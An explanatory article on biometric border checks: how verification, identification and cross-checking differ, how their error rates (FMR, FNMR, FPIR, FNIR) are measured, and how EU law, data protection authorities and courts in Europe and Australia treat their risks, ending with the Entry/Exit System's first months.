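# Biometric identification, verification and cross-checking at borders, and how their risks differ

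## The three functions and how their errors are measured

Biometric border control uses software to recognise travellers by their bodies, usually their faces or fingerprints. Border officers have long compared faces with passport photographs by eye. Since the early 2000s, governments have added cameras and scanners that make the comparison automatically, and databases of face images and fingerprints for the software to search. The attacks of September 2001 set off much of this work, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Biometrics, Migrants, and Human Rights*, and both the European Union and the United States chose fingerprints and digital photographs for their border checks. One of the EU's databases, the Entry/Exit System (EES), records the crossings, facial images and fingerprints of non-EU nationals on short stays.

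A photograph of a traveller can serve three purposes. Verification compares it with the single record for the identity she claims. Identification compares it with many records to find out who she is. Cross-checking consults records other than the one an officer first relied on, to confirm or contradict what the officer already knows about her. People who write border law and people who build border systems disagree about how much these differences should matter. Much of the disagreement concerns the errors each function produces and the travellers they affect.

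### One traveller, three questions

Verification checks whether a traveller is the person named in the passport, and it needs only two images. At an airport, the traveller lays the passport on a reader, which copies the photograph stored in the chip. A camera then takes a new picture of the traveller's face, and software compares it with the stored photograph.

The country also checks whether the traveller has visited before under another name. Her passport can't show this, because someone who overstayed a visa and later obtained a genuine passport in a new name will still pass verification. She therefore puts four fingers on a scanner, and software compares her prints with those of every earlier visitor on file. This search is identification, because it tries to establish who she is from her fingerprints alone. If it returns a record, the record will show the name she gave last time.

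Meanwhile the officer's computer sends her name and passport number to other databases, perhaps a list of stolen passports, the visa files and a register of police alerts, to check whether their records agree with the passport. If the visa file includes a photograph, the software may compare her face with that as well. All of this counts as cross-checking, even if the software doesn't compare her face again.

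Working systems combine these steps. In the lecture *Biometrics*, the American testing specialist James Wayman (2012) described the Australian SmartGate, which had two stages. At a kiosk, the traveller put an electronic passport into a reader, the system checked that the passport was valid and its holder eligible, and the traveller answered questions about health and character. At the gate, three cameras at different heights photographed the face for comparison with the passport picture, and a final clearance check followed. The design also had to include a check for persons of interest. If the gate stays shut, the traveller may not know which of these steps kept it shut.

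### From a face to a score

To compare two photographs, software first extracts features from each as numbers that should stay much the same across pictures of one person and differ between people. A stored set of these numbers is a template. The field's standard vocabulary, *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, reserves the word for features that software can compare directly with a new sample, so a photograph is not a template. Passport chips hold photographs, and the border system calculates the numbers from the photograph on the spot. The United Nations (2018), in a compendium on biometrics in counter-terrorism, explained that the International Civil Aviation Organization requires images in electronic passports so that states can move to better matching software later.

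The next step turns two sets of numbers into one similarity score. *A Framework for the Security and Privacy of Biometric System Constructions* (Grierson, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method for faces. Developers train a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space, so that pictures of similar faces land close together. The score measures how close two points are. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between the lines from the origin to each point. It equals the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the two lines' lengths. The result is 1 when the lines point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

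A score counts as a match if it is at or above a set number, called the threshold. People choose the threshold, usually the system's operator or its supplier, and the software applies it without any further judgement about the traveller.

The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), a study by a committee of American experts, concludes that a biometric system "measures similarity, not identity". It describes two kinds of variation that make it impractical to demand a perfect score. One person's face gives different numbers on different days, because she smiles, ages or stands in bad light. Two people's faces can also give nearly the same numbers, as with identical twins. Where the first kind of variation is large relative to the second, the scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs overlap, and no threshold separates them without error.

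The committee also warned that a match gives some confidence that both samples came from the same person, but none that the name, nationality or alert attached to the stored record is correct. If a clerk typed the wrong name into a visa file, a correct fingerprint match at the border will still return the wrong name.

### The four error rates

Two rates describe errors in one-to-one comparisons. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from different people that the software wrongly classifies as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly classifies as non-matches.

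An invented test shows how the two kinds of error are linked. An engineer runs twenty pairs of photographs through a system that scores their similarity from 0 to 100. The ten pairs that show the same person score 94, 91, 88, 86, 83, 79, 76, 71, 64 and 52. The ten pairs that show different people score 67, 58, 49, 44, 41, 36, 30, 27, 21 and 15. Because one pair of different people scores 67, higher than two of the same-person pairs, any threshold will misclassify at least one pair.

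| Threshold | Different people declared a match (FMR) | Same person declared no match (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 70 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 80 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 removes the false matches and turns away two honest people. Raising it again to 80 has no further benefit in this test and turns away three more. Good systems make far fewer errors, but raising the threshold still reduces false matches and increases false non-matches, which is why Wayman's lecture pairs each false non-match rate with the false match rate (FMR) at the same threshold. A supplier who advertises only a tiny FMR may simply have set the threshold very high.

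The zeros in the table also need care, since ten comparisons without an error prove very little. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) gives a rule of thumb that if *N* independent comparisons produce no errors, the true error rate can only be said to be below about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. Three hundred comparisons without an error therefore support a claim of 1% or less, while ten support a claim of only roughly 30% or less.

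Identification needs its own pair of error rates because the result of a search depends on comparisons with many stored records, together called the gallery. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them.

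Suppose the gallery holds five records and the threshold is 60. A first-time visitor, who has no record, scores 31, 44, 62, 28 and 39 against the five. The search returns the third record, so it counts towards the FPIR. A returning visitor scores 66 against his own old record and less than 50 against the rest, so the search correctly returns his record. If the operator raises the threshold to 70, the first-time visitor's search correctly returns nothing, but the returning visitor's search also returns nothing and counts towards the FNIR.

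FMR and FNMR are shares of comparisons, while FPIR and FNIR are shares of searches, so a search that returns two wrong people counts as one false positive. An FMR of 0.1% and an FPIR of 0.1% therefore describe quite different systems, especially because the FPIR depends on how many records the gallery holds. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary has an entry for FPIR but none for FNIR, although Wayman had already listed a false-negative rate for identification among the things an operational test should measure. ISO/IEC marked that edition for revision in January 2025.

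Some searches use no threshold. An operator can set the software to return a fixed number of the most similar records, such as ten, and leave the decision to a human examiner. That search returns ten records even for a person who has never had one. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, returning a list of candidates is not yet an identification decision, and the quality of the result depends heavily on the examiner.

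None of the four rates gives the chance that a particular result is wrong. Pato (2010), in a briefing on the National Research Council's study, noted that confidence in a result also depends on how common false claims are, which FMR and FNMR do not measure. If a system has an FMR and an FNMR of 0.1% each, and 100 of a million arriving travellers carry someone else's passport, the software will fail to match about 1,000 honest travellers and nearly all of the 100 impostors. About one in eleven of the roughly 1,100 people it sends to an officer will be an impostor. If 10,000 of the million were impostors, the same error rates would send about 11,000 people to the officer, and ten in every eleven would be impostors.

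The rates also leave out everyone whose face or fingerprints were never compared. SmartGate sent some people to an officer because they were under 18, had a damaged passport chip or did not look at the camera. Testers count a failure to capture a usable image separately, as a "failure to acquire", and use "false accept rate" and "false reject rate" for the results of a whole transaction. In Mansfield and Wayman's example, a gate that allows three attempts falsely rejects an honest traveller when each attempt ends in either a failed capture or a false non-match. The share of honest travellers whom a gate turns away can therefore differ a good deal from the FNMR in a supplier's brochure.

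### Where the definitions come from

EU law defines two of the three functions in Regulation (EU) 2019/817, which connects the Union's border and visa databases. Under Article 4(5), verification means comparing sets of data "to establish the validity of a claimed identity", a one-to-one check. Under Article 4(6), identification means "determining a person's identity through a database search against multiple sets of data", a one-to-many check. Article 4 does not define cross-checking.

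The three functions come from *How to do it right*, a paper by Abomhara, Yildirim Yayilgan and colleagues that offers border police a framework for thinking through the ethical, social and legal problems of biometrics. They wrote it as members of SMILE, an EU-funded project that aimed to cut the cost of security technology at land borders. Identification establishes who a person is, and verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. The paper describes cross-checking as verifying information through an alternative EU information system.

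The list of identification, verification and cross-checking is useful for describing what happens to a traveller, but it is not a technical standard. ISO/IEC divides biometric recognition into only verification and identification. *Biometrics 101*, by Bolle, Connell and colleagues at IBM, adds a third function, but it is "screening" rather than cross-checking.

Verification compares a sample with a single record, and identification searches through many. Cross-checking is defined by which records an officer consults and why, rather than by what the software does, so engineers don't list it separately. It can use almost any operation. The officer can compare a traveller's face with the photograph in her visa file, which is a one-to-one comparison, or search a police database for her fingerprints. The officer can also check her passport number against a list of stolen documents, which involves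 no biometric data.

Abomhara and colleagues use the term in this loose way. Their introduction lists cross-checking, identification and verification among the uses of biometric technology for border police. They later discuss checking travellers' data against the Schengen Information System, which holds European alerts on people and objects, and Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents. They call it disproportionate to systematically save everyone's data and cross-check it against law-enforcement databases, since most travellers are presumably innocent. Their objection concerns whose records the police open and on what grounds, not how the software compares faces.

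ISO/IEC and Regulation 2019/817 also define "match" differently. For ISO/IEC, a match is a decision that two biometric samples have the same source. The regulation's definition covers any correspondence that an automated comparison finds between personal data in the databases, so two identical passport numbers can also be a match.

Usage outside the standards is looser still. The Migration Policy Institute article calls one-to-one checks "authentication" and one-to-many checks "verification", which is close to the reverse of the EU's terms, though it correctly describes a one-to-many check as identifying one person from among many. The article cites sources from 2004, when terminology was less settled. ISO/IEC now advises against using "authentication" for either function. In a policy paper or a supplier's leaflet, "verification" may not mean a one-to-one check, but the number of records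 the system searches shows which function is meant.

A "one-to-one" comparison can involve more than one stored record. Some algorithms also compare the traveller's sample with a group of other people's records, then adjust the score according to whether her resemblance to the claimed record stands out. ISO/IEC still classes this as one-to-one because the final score concerns only her and one record. A check is a verification because of the claim it resolves, and the number of comparisons is secondary.

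### Positive and negative claims

Testing specialists distinguish between positive and negative claims. A positive claim asserts that a person is in the records, such as "I am the holder of this passport". A negative claim asserts that she is not, such as "I am not on your list" or "I have no other identity". A traveller who presents one passport at the border implicitly makes all three claims at once.

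James Wayman has argued for this distinction for decades. Mansfield and Wayman wrote in 2002 that the terms verification and identification did not cover every use of biometrics, and they classified claims as positive or negative and as explicit or implicit. An explicit claim names a particular identity, so software can test it against that one record. An implicit claim doesn't name one, so testing it may require searching the whole database.

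To test a positive claim, the software needs only one record, which the traveller supplies by handing over her passport. A negative claim gives the software no particular record to check. If she does have a second identity, its record could be anywhere in the gallery, and she is very unlikely to tell the officer where to look. The software therefore has to compare her with every record, or at least with every record that could be hers. Her claim stands if no comparison reaches the threshold, but a false negative is still possible.

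An officer can test a negative claim without biometrics by looking up the traveller's name on the list, which works if travellers use their own names. The National Research Council committee observed that documents and passwords are especially weak tools for keeping people out, because a person on a watchlist has little or no reason to present the right one.

Testing a negative claim normally requires a search, except when the claim is explicit, meaning that it concerns one particular record. Suppose a traveller has the same name as a wanted woman. The officer's screen shows an alert, and the traveller says she is someone else. If the alert includes fingerprints, a single comparison with hers can settle the matter, usually in her favour. This one-to-one comparison serves as a cross-check and clears a traveller whom a name search had wrongly flagged.

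The two kinds of claim also reverse the consequences of an error. When a traveller claims to be the passport holder, a false match lets an impostor through and a false non-match holds up an honest person. When she claims to have no other record, a false match holds up an honest person and a false non-match lets a fraud through. Writers on access control had therefore called a false match a "false acceptance", while writers on large identification systems called it a "false rejection". Mansfield and Wayman proposed that acceptance and rejection should always refer to the traveller's claim. The terms "false match" and "false non-match" avoid the confusion because they describe only the comparison, not what the operator does about it.

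In his 2012 lecture, Wayman argued that a system that tests positive claims can be voluntary, because there are other ways to show that someone is the holder of a document, such as having an officer look at the photograph. He saw no alternatives for negative claims and concluded that a system that tests them must be mandatory for all users. If travellers could decline a search for second identities, those who had one would decline. A government that wants this protection therefore has to collect fingerprints or faces from every traveller in the group concerned, nearly all of whom have no second identity. Wayman called a false match in such a system "inconvenient", which is too mild for a border, where the person may face questioning or miss a flight.

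### Watchlists

A watchlist is a gallery of people whom the authorities seek or want to keep out. Searching one is an unusual form of identification because most travellers do not belong in the gallery, so the search should normally return no match. A search of a visa database for a returning visitor, by contrast, should normally find a record.

The primer *Biometrics Frequently Asked Questions* calls a search *closed-set* if the person is known to be in the database and *open-set* if she may not be. Watchlist searches are open-set. In a closed-set test, the software only has to rank the records, and the tester reports how often the right one came first or among the first few. Wayman objected to such tests because they have no impostors and false matches are undefined in them. The percentage also depends on the size and contents of the database, so a product with 90% accuracy in one test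 may be better than a product with 95% in another. A closed-set figure is close to useless for a watchlist because it leaves out the travellers who are not on the list.

The balance between the errors also differs between verification and watchlist checks. Wayman noted that at large scale most claims of either kind are true. Most people who present a passport are its holder, so verification produces mainly false non-matches. Errors at a watchlist camera are mainly false positives, because most people who pass it are not on the list. If one traveller in 100,000 is on the list, the FNIR applies to that one person and the FPIR to the other 99,999.

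The United Nations compendium is stricter and advises that error rates "be applied only to the verification task". It explains that testers calculate the rates by comparing everyone in a fixed dataset with everyone else, whereas a watchlist will be checked against people from outside any dataset. This is a sound objection to assuming that an FMR measured in a laboratory will hold at an airport. It is a weaker objection to using the FPIR, which by definition counts only searches for people outside the gallery. But the outsiders in a test may differ in age, origin or image quality from the passengers at a particular airport, so an operator has to measure the FPIR there to know it.

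## The case for treating verification as the lower-risk function

EU legislators, European data protection authorities and several courts treat verification as less of a threat to people's rights than identification. Their standard example is the passport gate. The software compares the traveller's face with the picture in her own passport, so the government doesn't have to keep a copy. She knows about the check, because she has to put the passport on the reader and face the camera. The officer learns from the result only whether she is probably the person in the passport.

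Identification can differ from verification in all these respects. Software needs a stored collection of other people's faces or fingerprints to search for a match. A ceiling camera can photograph travellers without their noticing, and a successful search returns a name and whatever else is in the record. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide from a network of European digital-rights groups, adds that the usual label "one-to-many" understates how many people such a camera affects. EDRi prefers "many-to-many" because the software has to scan everyone who walks past, even if the police want only one person.

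The claim is a comparative one. These bodies accept that verification interferes with privacy, but they think it needs fewer safeguards.

### Verification in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, writes this comparison into law. Articles 3(35) and 3(36) distinguish identification from verification much as Regulation 2019/817 does, and Article 3(36) adds that verification uses biometric data the person provided earlier. Article 3(41) defines a narrower category, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance".

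The definitions help determine which systems fall under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Suppliers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, manage the risks, check the quality of their training and test data, build in logging and allow for human oversight. Point 1(a) of the annex covers remote biometric identification but exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. According to Recital 17, this is because verification is likely to have only "a minor impact" on fundamental rights, compared with systems that may process the data of many people without their involvement.

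Remote identification also has a stricter oversight rule. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for border control if legislators consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply these definitions to a border gate. A gate that compares a traveller's face only with the photograph in her passport chip does not perform remote identification, but it does if it also compares her face with a criminal database, such as one of Interpol's.

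The second half of that example is hard to reconcile with other examples in the same document. The Commission takes active involvement to mean consciously taking part, for instance by stepping in front of a sensor, and a notice about the camera is not enough. The guidelines therefore don't count it as remote identification when police photograph a suspect in custody and search a database for the face, or when visitors at the entrance to a fenced event stand in a marked zone and look at a scanner that checks them against a terrorism watchlist. A traveller at a passport gate does much the same. The Commission may think that she takes part in the verification but not in the search behind it, though the guidelines don't explain the difference.

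Whether a system is remote matters less at a border than elsewhere, because point 7(d) of Annex III covers any AI that public authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum or border control. The Commission reasons that a result there can immediately lead to extra screening, refusal of entry or detention, and that the traveller has little time or opportunity to contest it. A search at the gate is therefore high-risk whether or not it is remote. The main difference is that, according to the Commission, a system under point 1 also needs a third-party assessment.

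Point 7(d) exempts the verification of travel documents, which is not quite the same as the verification of travellers. The exemption clearly covers software that examines a passport for unusual inks, an invalid chip or a morphed photograph, which blends two people's faces. The Commission generally treats software that checks for a live face, rather than a mask or a printed picture, as high-risk at a border, but not if its only purpose is to prevent such deception during the one-to-one comparison of travellers with their own documents. On this reading, the ordinary passport gate falls outside both points of the annex.

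A gate that compares a returning visitor's face with her record in the EES is harder to classify. The comparison is one-to-one, so it meets the definition in Article 3(36), which doesn't specify where the earlier data must be stored. But the Commission describes verification more narrowly, as a comparison with data on a device, passport or identity card, or in a database that only the individual can unlock. The EES is not such a database. The check also goes beyond verifying a travel document, and point 7(d) includes systems that "recognise" people, which in ISO/IEC's vocabulary covers verification. There is a fair argument that this check is high-risk, even though it gives the same yes-or-no result as a passport gate.

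The Act's ban also depends on where identification takes place. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits the police from using real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to find certain victims and missing persons, prevent imminent threats and locate suspects in serious crimes. The Commission counts an airport's common areas and the street leading to a border crossing as publicly accessible, but not the area where officers check passports. The same live face search could therefore be illegal in the departure hall but only high-risk at passport control.

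### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

Under the revised Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is in service before the start date has to comply only if its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A border force that installs a face-search system in early 2027 may therefore have more than three years before the duties apply to it, whereas if it installs the same system in January 2028, they apply from the first day.

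The 2026 amendment did not change the separate timetable that Article 111(1) sets for the EU's large databases. These are listed in Annex X of the Act and include the Schengen Information System and the EES. AI components that enter service in them before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, according to the current text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The EES began operating in October 2025, so any AI component it has used from the start can be in service for more than five years before it must comply. None of these transitions delays the ban in Article 5(1)(h), which has applied since February 2025.

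### Four ways to store a passenger's face

Data protection authorities have examined the difference in more technical detail. In 2024 the French authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to speed passengers through security, baggage drop, boarding and lounges. The Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) tested four designs against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

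| Where the template is | Who controls access to it | Comparison | How long it stays there | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone, or on paper | The passenger | One-to-one | For example, until the passport expires | Acceptable in principle |
| In a database at the airport | The passenger, who has the key | One-to-one | For example, a year after the last flight | Acceptable in principle, if the operator can justify the period |
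| In a database at the airport | The airport operator | One-to-many | Typically 48 hours | Not acceptable |
| In the cloud | The airline or its cloud supplier | One-to-many | Possibly as long as the passenger has an account | Not acceptable |

In the phone design, the passenger enrols once and the airport keeps nothing. At a checkpoint, she shows a code containing her encrypted template to a machine with a scanner and a camera. The machine decrypts the template, compares it with her face and deletes the biometric data.

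In the design with a passenger-held key, the airport's database stores each passenger's encrypted template, and the passenger's code contains the key. The checkpoint machine sends the database only an index number, receives the encrypted template and decrypts it locally. An attacker who copied the whole database would still need a separate key for each passenger.

The Board accepted these two designs because the passenger has to act before anyone can use her template, and because safeguards can limit the damage from a breach. It required the operator to show that less intrusive methods would not work as well, and to offer an alternative to people who decline or whom the software fails to recognise. The operator also may not introduce a biometric check where nobody currently checks passengers' identity, since this would collect data that the airport now operates without.

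In the two designs that failed, the operator holds the keys and searches for each passenger among everyone enrolled, which might be the passengers expected over a few days or all of an airline's customers. The Board objected that a single breach could expose all of them, and that people can't replace a face as they can a password. It weighed these risks against "a slight increase in convenience and speed", which the operator could also achieve with a template on a phone or with no biometrics at all. Deleting the data after 48 hours reduced the risk, but the airport's version still failed, partly because an operator can change a retention period later.

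The passenger knowingly faces a camera in all four designs, so her knowledge can't explain the different outcomes. Her involvement would probably also keep all four outside the AI Act's category of remote identification. EDRi had also listed identification at a kiosk as acceptable if it follows the GDPR, but the Board found two forms of it that do not.

The opinion doesn't apply to border police. It excludes law enforcement, and it excludes border control because neither airports nor airlines carry it out. Some of its reasoning is still relevant, since a breach of a border database would harm travellers in the same way. But the Board was weighing that risk against shorter queues, and it might have reached a different conclusion about a border force, which would point to security and to finding people who use false identities.

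### What courts and a national legislature decided

The EU Court of Justice considered fingerprints in passports in *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (C-291/12, 2013). Michael Schwarz had applied to the German city of Bochum for a passport but refused to give the fingerprints that EU law required. The Court agreed with him that taking the prints and storing them in the passport interfered with his rights to private life and data protection. It also held that applicants do not really consent, because they need a passport to travel outside the EU.

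The Court still upheld the requirement because fingerprints made passports harder to forge and harder for the wrong person to use. Taking them was not an intimate procedure, and the only serious alternative, iris scanning, was less mature and more expensive. The method didn't have to be perfect, because a failed comparison led officers to look more closely and did not automatically bar the traveller. It also mattered that the EU regulation provided for keeping the prints only in the passport, which stays with its holder, and gave no legal basis for a central database. The German court that referred the case had raised the risk that governments might build one anyway, but the judges replied that this argument belonged in a challenge to a law that created one.

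The Court took a similar approach to identity cards in 2024, in *Landeshauptstadt Wiesbaden*, case C-61/22. It declared the EU regulation on identity cards invalid because legislators had used the wrong procedure, but kept it in force until it was replaced, by the end of 2026 at the latest. It accepted the fingerprint requirement itself, reasoning that a photograph alone was less reliable because a face changes with age, illness or surgery. Under the regulation, national authorities had to delete their copy of the prints once the holder had collected the card, and no later than 90 days after issue, unless other EU or national law required them to keep it. The Court again noted that the regulation provided no legal basis for a central database.

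These judgments support verification against a document the traveller carries. They don't settle whether a government may verify people against its own records, and the *Wiesbaden* judgment doesn't rule out national laws that let governments keep the fingerprints.

In March 2012, in decision 2012-652 DC, France's Constitutional Council struck down a central database that Parliament had approved to store passport and identity card data, including fingerprints, for almost the entire French population. The Council accepted that fighting identity fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the database a disproportionate interference with private life for several reasons taken together. The database would have been enormous, and it would have held fingerprints, which are especially sensitive because people leave them on objects unintentionally and others can compare those traces with the file. Its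 design also allowed searches for purposes other than checking a person's identity, and the law let the police use it for some of those purposes.

Because the Council weighed size, sensitivity and searchability together, its decision doesn't show which of them was decisive. Later events in France suggest that it was searchability. In October 2016 the government issued a decree creating a database for both passports and identity cards, which would hold the data of about 60 million people. The database was as large as the one the Council had rejected, but the decree ruled out identification, meaning searches that start from a face or a fingerprint. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the decree in 2018.

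Australia's Identity Verification Services Act 2023 regulates by function even more explicitly. It governs services that check people's details against government records, mostly for purposes other than border control, such as proving identity to an agency or a bank. In the one-to-one Face Verification Service, an organisation submits a photograph and a claimed identity and learns whether they match the official record. Government agencies and private companies can use it, generally with the person's consent. The one-to-many Face Identification Service can be used only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. A 2019 bill would have allowed one-to-many searches for much wider purposes, including general law enforcement, but a parliamentary committee sent it back for redrafting.

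The Australian government keeps the photographs in both cases, and the Act provides for a central store of driver's licence pictures. A supporter of the European argument therefore could not claim that verification is safer because it needs no database, and could argue only that it is safer because it gives a narrow answer.

### What the yes-or-no answer protects

Australia's one-to-one service helps protect people from being identified by strangers, even though the government has everyone's picture. Suppose a shop assistant photographs a stranger and wants to know her name. One-to-many software would supply it. The one-to-one service can't help unless the assistant already has a name to submit, and even then it only checks the face against that name. But someone who can submit the same face with ten thousand different names can run a search one comparison at a time, so the service has to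 restrict who may use it and how often.

Verification returns only a yes or a no, but that does not protect travellers from whoever keeps the records. Two border gates could use the same camera, software and threshold, with one comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in her passport chip and the other using her passport number to retrieve a photograph from a national database. If the two stored photographs are equally good, the gates should be equally accurate. But a thief who breaks into the database gets everyone's photograph, and the people who run it can record when and where each traveller crossed. A later government could also allow searches of the stored photographs. The gate that reads the chip creates none of these risks if it deletes the picture it takes.

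European data protection authorities drew attention to the risks of storing biometric data as early as 2003. *Biometrics in identity management*, a report from the EU-funded research network FIDIS, sets out the seven privacy risks they identified in a working paper that year. Four arise with central storage: unwanted identification, secret capture or surveillance, reuse for another purpose, and the use of a fingerprint or face as a common key to link databases. Theft, the exposure of sensitive information such as health or race, and false matches and non-matches can arise wherever the data are kept. Moving the template from a database to a passport chip therefore removes or reduces most of these risks, but matching errors will still occur.

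The function matters as well as the storage, as the Board's design with a passenger-held key shows. That design works because the checkpoint machine needs only one template, and the passenger brings the key to it. To identify an unknown passenger, the machine would have to compare her face with every template, and with ordinary encryption the operator would need every key. Verification therefore lets a designer give travellers their data, or at least control over them, which identification normally prevents. The function is a good guide to the lowest risk a designer can achieve, but a poor one to the risk of the system a government actually builds.

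Whether travellers know they are being checked also depends on how the system is designed. A visitor who puts four fingers on a scanner at passport control knows that her prints are being taken, even if the software then searches millions of records. Verification can also be secret. An airline that knows who should be in seat 14C could compare a picture from a cabin camera with that passenger's photograph on file without her knowledge. This would be a one-to-one check, but it would lack the active involvement that is supposed to make verification reassuring. EDRi also warns that some suppliers market identification systems as verification to make them sound less risky. A regulator who relies on the label could miss both secret verification and mislabelled identification.

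### When the traveller cannot refuse

Critics object that a compulsory one-to-one check is still an intrusion, however little information it returns. EDRi thinks verification respects people's rights only if they have a genuine alternative, such as a PIN for a phone or a staffed desk at passport control. It points out that several data protection authorities have found even verification unacceptable in schools and workplaces, where people can't easily say no to whoever is in charge. It sees a similar imbalance of power when officers use fingerprint scanners on migrants.

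Travellers at a border have little power to refuse biometric checks. Officers refuse entry to visitors who will not give their photograph or fingerprints for the EES. The Data Protection Board, by contrast, assumed that airport passengers would choose face recognition freely, and wrote that those who declined should not suffer for it, for example through much longer queues. Its approval of one-to-one checks therefore can't simply be applied to borders, where travellers don't have that choice.

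Defenders of the distinction can concede all of this, as the Court did in *Schwarz*. It accepted that passport applicants had not consented and asked whether the interference was limited to what its purpose required. One limit it relied on was that the prints stayed in the passport. On this view, a compulsory check needs a law that restricts what officers collect, where they keep it and what they use it for. A one-to-one comparison with a passport chip can meet this test more easily than a search, because it needs less data about fewer people.

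That is a good reply to anyone who thinks that compulsion makes the two functions equally bad. It is a weaker defence of the AI Act, which exempts one-to-one passport gates from the high-risk duties altogether. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply to these gates, but neither contains the Act's detailed requirements on test data, accuracy and logging. These bear on how often a gate wrongly rejects travellers, and whether it does so more often for some groups than others. A supplier that sells the same face-matching algorithm for a watchlist search and for a passport gate will have to meet those requirements only for the search, although an error in either can make an honest traveller miss a flight.

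## The case that borders also need identification and cross-checking

Even an error-free passport gate would admit a woman who holds two genuine passports in different names, because the photograph in each is hers. She may have two nationalities and a different name in each passport, she may have changed her name legally, or she may have bribed a registry clerk. A border officer can't inspect the foreign records behind a passport, and comparing the woman's face with the photograph doesn't correct them.

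Border authorities can therefore accept that verification intrudes less on travellers and still object that it gives them too little information. For example, most short-term visitors to the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that share an external border, may stay for up to 90 days in any 180. The limit applies to the person, but until recently officers enforced it by reading passport stamps. A visitor with two passports could spend January to March in Spain on one and return in April on the other, which would have no stamps. A second name can also hide an earlier refusal, a deportation or a police alert.

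Verification can confirm that a wanted man is the holder of his own passport, but an officer must cross-check other records to find out that he is wanted. If he travels under a different name from the one on the alert, the officer needs to search by biometrics, such as his face or fingerprints, instead.

Verification can also go wrong when a genuine passport contains a photograph manipulated to resemble two people, since both may match it at a gate. A gate that relies on the picture in the chip has no independent record of who the rightful holder is.

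### From a name search to a fingerprint search

The EU built this reasoning into the law that created the Entry/Exit System, *Regulation (EU) 2017/2226 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Article 6 lists combating identity fraud among the system's aims, along with monitoring the length of stays and letting officers check earlier refusals electronically. The rules for border officers, in the chapter *Entry and use of data by competent authorities*, begin with verification.

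Suppose a visitor arrives from a country whose citizens need no visa. Under Article 23, the officer first searches the EES with the details in her passport: her name, date of birth, nationality and sex, and the document's type, number, issuing country and expiry date. This search uses no biometrics. If it finds a file, the officer compares her face or fingerprints with those stored in it. If one comparison fails, the officer must try the other.

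For a traveller who needs a visa, the officer also searches the Visa Information System (VIS), the EU's database of visa applications. The EES normally keeps only a facial image of visa holders, because the VIS already has their fingerprints. To verify a visa holder's fingerprints, the officer therefore compares them with the VIS record.

These comparisons can catch some frauds that a passport gate would miss. Article 15 requires officers to take the stored facial image live, though in rare cases, when the quality is too poor, they may copy it from the passport chip instead. If two people share a passport with a manipulated photograph, the EES will normally hold a live picture of whoever used it first. The second person may match the passport but not that picture. This check is a one-to-one verification against a government record and doesn't require a search.

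Article 23 allows identification when a search by passport details finds no file, when verification fails, or when the officer doubts the traveller's identity. The first condition covers everyone new to the system, so a fingerprint search is part of an ordinary first registration and requires no suspicion. The article gives officers "access to data for identification" without explicitly ordering a search, but a later paragraph is worded as if they have run one.

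Article 27, in the chapter *Use of the EES by other authorities*, governs the search. Officers may search with fingerprints, or with fingerprints and a facial image, but never with the face alone. If the prints are unusable or the search fails, they use the passport details instead. The biometric search therefore does not cover young children and others who are exempt from fingerprinting.

Article 27 permits the search only to identify either a person who may already be registered in the EES under a different identity, or a person who does not meet, or no longer meets, the conditions for entry or stay. The second purpose is much wider than the first, but a border officer can still search only in one of the three situations in Article 23. Immigration officers inside the Schengen area can run the same search in those situations.

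If the EES search finds nothing, identification continues in the VIS, but at a border the officer must first consult the VIS through its ordinary lookup and verification procedures. Searching the VIS matters for people who have travelled both with and without a visa. A dual national might get a visa on one passport and later arrive on another that doesn't require one. Her fingerprints are in the VIS, so a fingerprint search of the EES will normally miss her.

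The system should catch the woman with two passports when she first uses the second. The officer finds no file under the new name, searches her fingerprints and gets the file under the old one, which shows her entries, exits and refusals. If the search misses her, she gets a second file. On later visits, the officer will find whichever file matches the passport she presents, her face will match, and Article 23 will not trigger another search unless the officer has doubts. The system's defence against double identities therefore depends heavily on the fingerprint search at the first registration under each name.

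A fingerprint match that links two names doesn't prove fraud. Article 14 requires officers to add documents and identities that a traveller has used legitimately to the traveller's existing file. A woman who marries, takes a new surname and renews her passport may look like a newcomer in the first search. The fingerprint search lets the officer find and update her old file, keeping her travel history in one place. Identification can help honest travellers this way, provided the officer recognises an innocent explanation.

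### Results in the first year

The EES began operating on 12 October 2025. According to the German news agency dpa, by late December the European Commission had counted about 100 cases of identity fraud uncovered with its help, out of more than 13.3 million entries and exits, or about one case for every 133,000 crossings. Biometric data was involved in 60% of the crossings. If all the cases came from those crossings, the rate among them was about one in 80,000.

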